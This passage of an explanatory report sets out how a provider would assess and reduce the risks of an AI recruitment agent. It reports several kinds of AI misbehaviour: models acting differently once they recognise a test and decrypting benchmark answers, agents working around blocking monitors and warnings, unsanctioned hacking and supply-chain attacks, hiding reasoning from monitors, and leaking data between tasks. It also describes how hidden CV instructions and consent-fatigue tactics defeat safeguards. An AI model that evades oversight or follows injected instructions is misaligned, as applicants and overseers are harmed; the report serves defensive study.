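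*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what was being tested. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

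Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. This is more consistent with peralice's finding than it may seem, because the sentence added in that test also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured. A provider therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that agents always behave better when they notice a test.

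METR raised a related doubt in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so reassuring results from the same methods would be weak evidence that a more capable model was also low-risk.

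### More realistic tests and a look inside the model

The most direct way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test look like ordinary work. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as it did for real conversations. But replays cannot cover dangerous situations that have not yet come up in real use, which are often the ones safety testers care about most.

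Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that noticing the test had been improving its results, though suppressing these features could also disturb other behaviour.

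Anthropic has since built this kind of inspection into its automated audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity checks each record for signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and a judge scores how far this shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached the level at which treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell which way to adjust the results.

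Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They recreated the hacking exercise from the July incident and found that the model often concluded that nobody was real, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

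The recruitment agent's provider usually cannot look inside a model it buys from another company, so it depends mostly on making its tests realistic. Its test mailbox should contain old threads and irrelevant messages, and its invented CVs should be as untidy as real ones. It should also keep this material off the public web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a published test of web research and decrypted the answers. The recruitment agent searches the web for every candidate, so it could easily find a page that identifies the invented ones.

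## Estimating and accepting risk when some failures are still unknown

Suppose the provider has run the recruitment agent through 2,000 test episodes, each dealing with one application. The agent had no severe failures, such as sending one candidate's scores to another, but it had 14 kinds of minor failure. Five of these appeared in only one episode, and three appeared in exactly two. The provider must now estimate the risk, including the risk from failures the test missed, and decide whether it is acceptable.

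### A small risk matrix

Many companies compare severity and probability in a grid called a risk matrix. A simple one for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Severity of harm | Under 1 in 10,000 episodes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Over 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: unlawful rejection, leak of private data | Reduce if possible | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate: lost interview slot that the recruiter can restore | Acceptable | Reduce if possible | Unacceptable |
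| Minor: email that names the wrong vacancy | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce if possible |

The matrix avoids the misleading multiplication of FMEA scores, but it is coarse. A failure in one episode out of 9,000 is in the same column as one that is almost 90 times as frequent. The columns also leave out how much employers use the agent. If they run 10,000 episodes a day between them, a failure at the upper limit of the rarest column, one in 10,000 episodes, happens about once a day on average.

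The severity of an agent's failure is hard to judge because, as Faroldi points out, it depends partly on what the agent does next. Wrongly rejecting a candidate is a moderate failure while the interview slot is still free, but it becomes severe if the agent gives the slot to someone else. According to iTeh Standards, the draft standard prEN 18228 does not require a numerical measure of severity, so the provider can describe such cases in words.

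The probability of failure is uncertain because a new agent has no history of use and its failures depend on what applicants write and how employers set it up. Testing can narrow the range of estimates, but only under certain assumptions.

### What 2,000 episodes without a severe failure show

Let p be the probability of a severe failure in one episode. The chance that one episode goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that 2,000 independent episodes all go well is (1 − p)^2,000. The provider looks for the value of p at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

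(1 − p)^2,000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 2,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

This shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives a 95% upper limit. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of tests this size would find no severe failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 0.15%, which would mean 15 severe failures a day at 10,000 episodes a day.

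In the matrix, 0.15% is in the middle column, so the test has not shown that the risk of leaked scores is tolerable. The provider would need 30,000 clean episodes to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, and three million to bring it down to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every severe failure. If the provider's checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.3%.

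### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

The rule of three applies to a failure the provider has already defined. The provider can use the 14 minor kinds to learn something about failures nobody has defined, with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. Biologists use this method to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen, and *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the same kind of species discovery.

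Imagine adding one more episode to the test, and assume that no episode contains more than one kind of failure. The extra episode shows a new kind only if that kind occurs exactly once among all 2,001 episodes. If the episodes are independent and the conditions constant, each of the 2,001 is equally likely to have come last. The chance of a new kind therefore equals the expected share of episodes whose kind of failure occurs only once. The provider can estimate that share from the test:

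5 / 2,000 = 0.25%

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the exact version, which uses the expected count for 2,001 episodes instead of the observed count for 2,000. This makes almost no difference here.

At 10,000 episodes a day, about 25 a day would show a kind of failure that the test never produced. A few recurring kinds could account for all of them.

This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only five kinds of failure that occurred once. By chance, there could easily have been three or eight, which would have made the estimate 0.15% or 0.4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a bound on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare each kind is. For 2,000 episodes at 95% confidence, that bound is more than four percentage points, which is far too wide to be useful here.

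### How many kinds are missing

The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds of failure. Suppose first that every rare kind appears λ times on average in a test of this size. The expected numbers of kinds that appear never, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

The test produced five kinds once and three kinds twice, so λ/2 = 3/5 and λ = 1.2. The number that never appeared is then 5/1.2, or about four. The general formula is:

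unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2

Some kinds of failure are much rarer than others. The rarest add to the number of unseen kinds but hardly ever appear even once, so the formula tends to underestimate that number. The provider should therefore expect at least 18 kinds of failure in total. The calculation gives no maximum and does not measure how serious the unseen kinds are.

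Both estimates depend on how finely reviewers sort the failures. Suppose a second reviewer splits two of the kinds seen twice into two kinds each, leaving nine kinds seen once and one seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.25% to 0.45%, and the Chao1 estimate rises from four unseen kinds to about 40, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The provider should settle its categories before counting and check that reviewers apply them consistently.

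### Attackers, changed conditions and linked episodes

All three calculations assume that real episodes resemble the test episodes and that no episode affects another.

Attackers break the first assumption because they choose their inputs. Suppose a hidden instruction in a CV works one time in 1,000. A fraudster who submits it in 1,000 fake applications has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng et al. (2026) found that models that look robust in standard tests can quickly become much riskier when an attacker makes many attempts in parallel. An attacker who learns from each attempt can improve the odds further.

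Conditions can change even without an attacker, such as when an employer starts to advertise in another language or the model's provider releases an update. Even small differences between a simulation and real use can matter, as OpenAI found when its forecast for calculator hacking was about 20 times too low.

Episodes are linked if the agent carries information from one to the next. Suppose the 2,000 applications were for 20 vacancies and the agent kept notes on each vacancy. One false note could affect all 100 applications for that vacancy. In the worst case, the provider has only 20 independent observations, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/20, or 15%.

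Linked episodes can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If the agent keeps rereading the same note, a failure that would have occurred once may occur 40 times and no longer count as a kind seen once. Clearing the memory between episodes would make them independent, but it would also hide every failure that memory causes. It is better to test many more vacancies and treat each one as a single observation.

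### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A test can provide more information than a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They fitted a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities against the logarithm of the number of queries, then extended the line to much larger numbers of queries.

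The recruitment provider could do something similar by giving the agent each test CV many times and recording how often the agent leaks a score. A CV that causes a leak in one run out of 500 would probably pass a single test, but its leak rate helps the provider estimate how likely the worst CV among the next 100,000 is to cause a leak.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of trials, which forecast how dangerous the worst query would be, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of those trials, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

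These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and the misuse trials involved attackers who did not adapt. The researchers also had to specify the harmful behaviour first, so the method can predict how often a known failure will happen at scale but cannot find unknown ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues make a related criticism in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They argue that current safety evaluations focus on which inputs cause harm and neglect that the same input may produce a harmful answer only once in a great many tries.

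Repeating every test thousands of times is expensive, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines how to choose which prompts to retest among those that passed. A prompt that fails one time in 20 still has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row, which would make it look the same as a prompt that almost never fails. The paper's hypothesis is that prompts with similar features fail at similar rates, so a program can use the failures from a quick first round to choose which of the passing prompts to test more. If the recruitment agent often misreads two-column CVs, for example, the provider would rerun the two-column CVs that passed. This approach could draw attention away from failures unlike those already found.

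*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (November 2026), a structural reliability engineering study, measured how far a risk estimate falls short when it misses part of the danger. It used benchmark problems with known failure modes, on which a program estimates the total probability of failure from a limited number of simulations. In one group of runs, the program's median estimate was 99% of the true probability when it had learned all the failure modes, but 67% when it misjudged at least one by more than a factor of two. In the worst case, the estimate was 6% of the true probability.

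In the study, a poorly learned failure mode always led to an underestimate of the risk. The study does not show how often this happens in systems whose failure modes are unknown. But a provider that adds up the risks of the failures it has listed should treat the total as a minimum.

### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

Carmakers have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as US drivers. The calculation uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

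ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though no component of the car is faulty. A camera may work perfectly, for example, while the software mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the recruitment agent, the areas would look like this:

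| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A CV in an ordinary format | A CV with hidden instructions |
| **Unknown** | An odd layout that nobody has tried and the agent reads correctly | Until a test revealed it, the email to a candidate's co-author |

The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas, using analysis and testing to find unknown hazards and redesign to make known ones harmless. The developer can also restrict where the car may drive, which removes whole groups of scenarios. A recruitment provider could likewise limit its agent to languages it has tested.

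Under ISO 21448, the developer sets validation targets in advance, explores varied and partly random conditions, and then argues from the results that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The developer does not have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. The Good–Turing estimate could support this kind of argument for an agent, particularly if it keeps falling while the tests become more varied. If the provider only repeats similar tests, the estimate will fall without the agent becoming safer.

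The approach is harder to apply to agents. Engineers can describe much of a driving scenario by its road layout, weather and traffic, but an applicant can write anything to the recruitment agent. ISO 21448 also leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, and such attacks make up much of this agent's risk.

### Faroldi's two measures

Faroldi proposes two ways to measure the risk of an agent with a limited job. One is the expected gap between ideal behaviour and what the agent does:

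risk = average of (ideal performance − actual performance)

To use it for the recruitment agent, the provider would need to know the ideal ranking for each vacancy, but experienced recruiters often disagree on what that ranking is.

The other measure uses constraints that the agent must not break. The provider estimates the probability of breaking each one, multiplies it by a weight for seriousness and adds up the results. With invented numbers:

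| Constraint | Weight | Probability per episode | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send one applicant's data to another | 100 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Never reject anyone before the recruiter's review | 50 | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| Always name the right vacancy | 1 | 3% | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | | **0.18** |

This suits unlisted failures better, because an unexpected sequence of steps still counts if it breaks a constraint. But the total leaves out any harm that breaks none of the constraints, and the choice of weights can distort priorities. In this example, the provider would lower the total more by correcting every vacancy name than by halving the number of data leaks, so it should also set a separate limit for each serious constraint.

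Faroldi suggests that harmonised standards could include both measures. The measures work only if the evaluator knows the ideal behaviour or can estimate how often the agent will break its constraints across all its possible runs. Faroldi considers this impossible for a truly general agent.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the draft standard, top management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria that determine which cells of the risk matrix are marked "unacceptable". There are separate procedures for individual residual risks and for the overall risk. The definitions that iTeh Standards reproduces describe consultation as a useful way to take different views into account, and they allow "proxies", such as advocacy groups, to represent the people affected. People who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, which would include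 many job applicants.

The draft defines the objective evidence behind the criteria as data that support the existence or truth of something. For the recruitment agent, the provider might use court rulings on discrimination, interviews with applicants, and figures on how often human recruiters make the same mistakes.

Even with the same error rate as a human recruiter, the agent could still do more harm to particular people. An applicant misjudged by a recruiter can try another employer, but the agent may make the same mistake at every employer that uses it. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for some 80 to 100 jobs at companies he believed used Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down, and he brought a complaint alleging discrimination by race, age and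 disability.

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung (2025) question whether providers should judge the acceptability of risks at all, because the people who bear those risks may see them very differently. Under the Act, providers of recruitment software can assess their own compliance, and no authority has to approve the product first. Smuha and Yeung cite a two-year comparison in which toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. This evidence is only suggestive, because recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys.

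Smuha and Yeung also find Article 9(3) ambiguous. A provider could read it as permission to ignore any risk it cannot reduce. They point to a better reading, under which a system with an unacceptable risk that cannot be reduced must stay off the market.

The people who write the standards have influence too. Yeung, who represented equality bodies on the drafting committee, explains in Green's *Protecting the public from 'lawless AI'* that the work depends on volunteers and that mainly big technology companies can afford to send them. The Commission has tried to keep some control by taking the exceptional step of joining working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights (Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux*, 2026).

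### Whether rights can be managed like physical risks

Yeung also asks whether a company can manage interference with fundamental rights as it manages injuries from machines. Smuha and Yeung argue that engineers can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, whereas rights are political constructs. To decide whether someone has violated a right, a court considers the right's scope, the circumstances, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Smuha and Yeung doubt that a general standard can turn this reasoning into measurements, yet CENELEC's rules require "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods".

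If the recruitment agent reads candidates' personal blogs, the provider can count how often it does so, but the count does not show whether reading them was justified. That depends on what each blog contains, whether it is relevant to the job and what the candidate could reasonably expect.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that companies had never before used the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that methods for fundamental rights are also less developed than those for physical safety. In December 2025 FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, reported that providers generally knew about risks to privacy and non-discrimination, but many had not considered other rights. For instance,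 providers of software that assesses children's reading often did not consider the right to education.

Yeung still thinks companies should manage these risks. MacLaren and colleagues, including Yeung, call for robust risk management for fundamental rights, partly because few victims can afford to go to court, and they accept that no process will eliminate every violation. In Green's article, Yeung criticises the best-known impact assessments for borrowing too little from safety engineering. These positions are compatible because a provider can search for violations and test its safeguards as systematically as an engineer, while using legal reasoning to decide what is justified.

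Numbers are useful for detecting discrimination. MacLaren and colleagues describe how iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, more than 200 people in all. An average over all applicants can hide such a pattern. If the recruitment agent wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, all of them over 60, and people over 60 make up 5% of applicants, it wrongly rejects one in five people over 60.

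The provider therefore has to calculate a separate error rate for each group, using far less evidence. If 100 of the 2,000 test applications came from people over 60 and none led to a severe failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for that group, 20 times the limit for applicants as a whole.

### The draft standard's approach to rights

The definitions in the public part of prEN 18228 distinguish absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, such as privacy, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. The draft also identifies "privately enforceable" rights, which companies as well as governments are legally responsible for protecting, for example under data protection and discrimination laws.

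Annex C applies these distinctions to the criteria for acceptable risk. According to the contents list published by DIN, Germany's standards body, the annex first covers who has a legal duty to respect a right, then the right's scope, strength and character, and finally how to assess the extent of an interference. This order suggests that a provider should settle the legal questions before grading severity.

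If candidates' scores leaked, the provider would first note that data protection law binds private companies. Privacy is a qualified right, but sending the scores to a rival applicant serves no purpose that could justify the interference. The provider would then assess the extent of the interference, such as how many people's scores leaked and what they revealed. Storing a CV to assess it could be justified, because the employer needs the CV to fill the job.

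This partly answers Yeung's objection, because the provider has to consider the particular right and not just score it. However, the annex is only informative, so a provider may use another method. The provider must also still decide how rare an unjustified leak has to be. Every such leak is unlawful, but no finite test can show that the probability is zero. A provider that cannot defend any particular rate to the applicants could instead remove the agent's ability to cause the harm, for instance by giving it an email tool that cannot access scores.

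## Reducing risk and checking that the reduction works

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets an order for reducing risks. The provider first designs the system to eliminate or reduce each risk as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds protective measures against the risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers the information they need to use the system properly and, where appropriate, training.

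Product-safety engineers work in the same order. Feakins and colleagues describe eliminating the hazard as the first line of defence. If the hazard cannot be eliminated, as when a nuclear plant needs a harmful chemical, the people who handle the chemical get protective equipment.

### Taking away the ability to reject applicants

The provider can remove the recruitment agent's ability to send rejections without changing the product's purpose, because the agent can still rank applicants and arrange interviews.

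The provider has to do this in software, because an agent that can write free text to applicants can write a rejection, whatever its instructions say. The email tool could offer a few fixed templates, such as an interview invitation, in which the agent fills in only the name and time. The recruiter would write all other messages. The provider would also have to remove the agent's permission to cancel interviews, because applicants may take the calendar's automatic cancellation notice as a rejection.

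Some employers will want the agent to handle rejections anyway. The provider could then make the email tool hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it. As a last resort, the provider could warn recruiters in the instructions for use that the agent sometimes confuses applicants with the same surname, and ask them to check for this.

The order matters more when some failures are unlisted:

| Cause of a wrongful rejection | Agent cannot send rejections | Recruiter approves each one | Warning to the employer |
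|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants share a surname | Prevented | Prevented if the recruiter notices | Helps if the recruiter remembers it |
| The agent uses an outdated list | Prevented | Prevented if the recruiter remembers the change | Helps if the provider knew of the problem |
| Something nobody has thought of | Prevented | Prevented only if the email looks wrong | No warning exists |

Removing the ability prevents only the harms that depend on it. The agent can still rank an applicant unfairly, and the recruiter may then reject that person by hand.

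A provider could keep removing tools to reduce risk until the agent was useless, so the duty to reduce risk needs a limit. British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a company may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act mentions technical feasibility but not cost. A provider would therefore have a weak argument for keeping automatic rejections only because employers find them convenient.

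### What the main measures assume

Each protective measure works only under certain conditions:

| Measure | In the recruitment agent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions enforced outside the model | The email tool refuses any address that is not an applicant's | The tool has no gaps, and no other tool can do the same thing |
| Separating trusted and untrusted content | A model without tools reads each CV and fills in a form | The form is too narrow to carry an instruction |
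| Human approval | A recruiter confirms each cancelled interview | The recruiter reads the request and can tell if it is wrong |
| Spending and rate limits | The agent sends at most 20 emails an hour | The harm grows with the number of actions |
| Rollback | The software can restore earlier rankings | Someone notices before people act on the error |
| Training the model | The model learns to ignore commands in documents | Future attacks resemble those used in training |

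An agent may look for gaps in its permissions without any attacker's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what agents do after a second model blocks one of their commands. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, usually by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment, Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the attempts.

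More capable models need stronger barriers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a July 2026 incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI therefore combines isolation with alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. The recruitment agent has five narrow tools and no code interpreter, so its provider can rely more confidently on access controls.

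The provider could separate trusted from untrusted content by having a model with no access to tools read the CVs. That model would fill in a form with fields such as years of experience, and the model that controls the tools would see only the form. Hidden text in a CV could no longer make the agent email other candidates' scores, but it could still make the first model write 15 years of experience instead of two.

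Content can also pass between tasks that should stay separate. OpenAI tested Dots, its always-on personal agents, on series of related tasks in which the limits on what the agents could do often changed. Reviewers flagged moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into another, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. The recruitment provider could reduce this risk by starting a new session for each vacancy.

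A limit of 20 emails an hour does not prevent a one-off leak, but it limits the harm when a fault repeats. A recruiter who notices after an hour has to apologise to 20 people instead of 400. An attacker could also exploit the limit by submitting hundreds of fake applications to use up the agent's daily budget, leaving genuine applicants to wait.

Rollback can restore a ranking but not an interview slot that another applicant has already used. But a delay can make some actions reversible. If the email tool holds each invitation for 30 minutes, the recruiter can withdraw a mistaken one before it is sent.

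### Approval requests that people stop reading

Microsoft's red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. One method was to exploit consent fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Suppose a recruiter gets 300 requests a day, three of them wrong, and each takes 12 seconds to read. The recruiter could approve them all unread, save an hour a day and still be right 99% of the time.

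Microsoft's testers also split harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to need approval, and manipulated agents in which the model controlled when approval was requested. An approval step that people can bypass may be worse than none, because the provider relies on it and the log shows that a person agreed.

Microsoft recommends that ordinary software decide when approval is necessary. The software should base the approval request on the actual tool call, because the agent's own description may be misleading, and it should list each action separately when a request combines several. The level of approval should depend on how many people an action affects and whether anyone can reverse it. The recruitment agent could save scores without asking, and a recruiter could approve invitations in small batches, but the recruiter would need to decide on each interview cancellation individually,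 with the application open.

The provider also has to check that recruiters read what they approve. Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by adding images of fake weapons to real X-ray pictures. Similarly, the recruitment software could occasionally show a recruiter a clearly wrong request and record whether the recruiter refuses it. The email tool would never carry out these test requests, even if a recruiter approved them.

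OpenAI measured a weaker form of approval, a written policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The tests used realistic office software and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The figures are the percentages of harmful outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
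| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for the older model, but made little difference to the newer model's rate and did not reduce its data leaks. A provider that changes models therefore has to measure each safeguard's effect again. A written policy also works only if the model follows it, whereas an email tool that requires approval before sending works whether or not the model complies.

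### Published figures for prompt injection

Laboratories have published some figures on how often attacks succeed, before and after protections are added, against agents that read hostile content. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without its new protections and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the protections reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

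Anthropic's system card of 5 February 2026 shows that attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Superalign reports that the target was Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and that no attack succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment.

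Even without safeguards, more than a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts. If every case had been equally vulnerable, that many attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. A provider can learn more from finding out which of its agent's tasks are vulnerable than from the average attack success rate.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own automated attacker succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also published estimates by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra would succeed. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated computers.

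| Target | What changed | How the testers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | Protections added | Share of 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Safeguards added | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| OpenAI models, internal test, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| OpenAI models, Gray Swan test, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

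The rows cannot be used to rank the companies, because the attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. OpenAI's internal figure is probably the most flattering. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker, which OpenAI uses both to train its models and to test them, so the tests may resemble attacks the model saw in training. Gray Swan's result is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources.

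A buyer also has to check which kind of attack a figure covers. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation. For a recruitment agent that reads strangers' CVs, the figure for hidden attacks matters.

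The closest published test to the recruitment agent's work involved Dots. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks. The attacking model knew the agent's tools and its rules on asking for confirmation, but none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the emails were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.02% on the chance that an attack succeeds. However, emails in the same run share a history. If only the runs count as independent, the upper limit is 3% per run.

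### Testing again after a fix

Suppose testers put hidden instructions in 400 CVs, and 40 of them make the recruitment agent raise a score. The provider adds a filter that removes invisible text, and none of the same 400 CVs raises a score any more. The provider then explains the filter to the testers and asks for 400 new attacks. They write their instructions in ordinary visible sentences, and 25 succeed. The filter has reduced the success rate from 10% to about 6%, not to the 0% measured with the old CVs.

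Researchers found in 2025 that attackers who adapted to published defences could defeat most of them, including many whose developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The provider also has to check the filter for side effects. Scanning programs often add an invisible layer of text to make documents searchable. If the software relies on that layer to read scanned CVs, the filter would make those CVs appear empty, and the applicants would get low scores. Testing only hostile CVs would not reveal this, so every retest should include ordinary ones.

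OpenAI's results include a similar trade-off. GPT-6 Sol responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology questions in one test, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also unnecessarily refused 3.6% of harmless questions, up from 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests but was harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

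A new test can even reverse an earlier result. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises that offered a shortcut through systems outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used different scenarios and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Both tests ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without becoming more cautious in general.

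Repeated testing can also make an unsafe agent appear safe by chance. Suppose an unsafe version of the agent has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If the provider makes ten changes that achieve nothing and repeats the test after each one, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The provider should therefore record every attempt and withhold some test cases from the engineers working on the fixes.

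Providers can stop adding fixes when the agent meets the limits they set beforehand, fresh attacks no longer reveal new kinds of failure, and the fixes' side effects are acceptable. If repeated fixes do not achieve this, providers can remove the risky capability from the design or decide not to release the agent.

### Judging the overall residual risk

Safeguards that each look strong can fail together. Suppose a filter misses 5% of manipulated CVs and a recruiter misses 10% of the false scores that result. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of manipulated CVs get through. But a CV that deceives the agent may also lead it to write a convincing explanation of the score. If the recruiter then misses half of the false scores, 2.5% get through.

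To make the overall judgement, the provider therefore has to list what its safeguards have in common. If the same recruiter has to check cancelled interviews, doubtful scores and unusual emails, all three checks could fail when that recruiter is busy.

OpenAI accepted some remaining risk when it released Dots with known vulnerabilities. Before the release, human testers found weaknesses in how the agent handled sensitive information and how it asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its policies and retested selected scenarios. It argued that the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, along with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. This argument is weaker if attackers share working methods or automate the preparation.

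### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Article 9 does not require one, but it is a practical way to justify the judgement about overall residual risk. Part of a safety case for the recruitment agent might read:

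- Claim: the agent does not tell applicants that they have been rejected while the employer is still considering them.
- Argument: the agent has no means of sending a rejection or cancelling an interview.
- Evidence: the permissions of both tools, and 1,000 failed attempts to make the agent send a rejection.
- Assumption: employers cannot add their own email templates.

A reviewer can challenge each part. If employers can add templates, the argument fails, however many tests the agent has passed.

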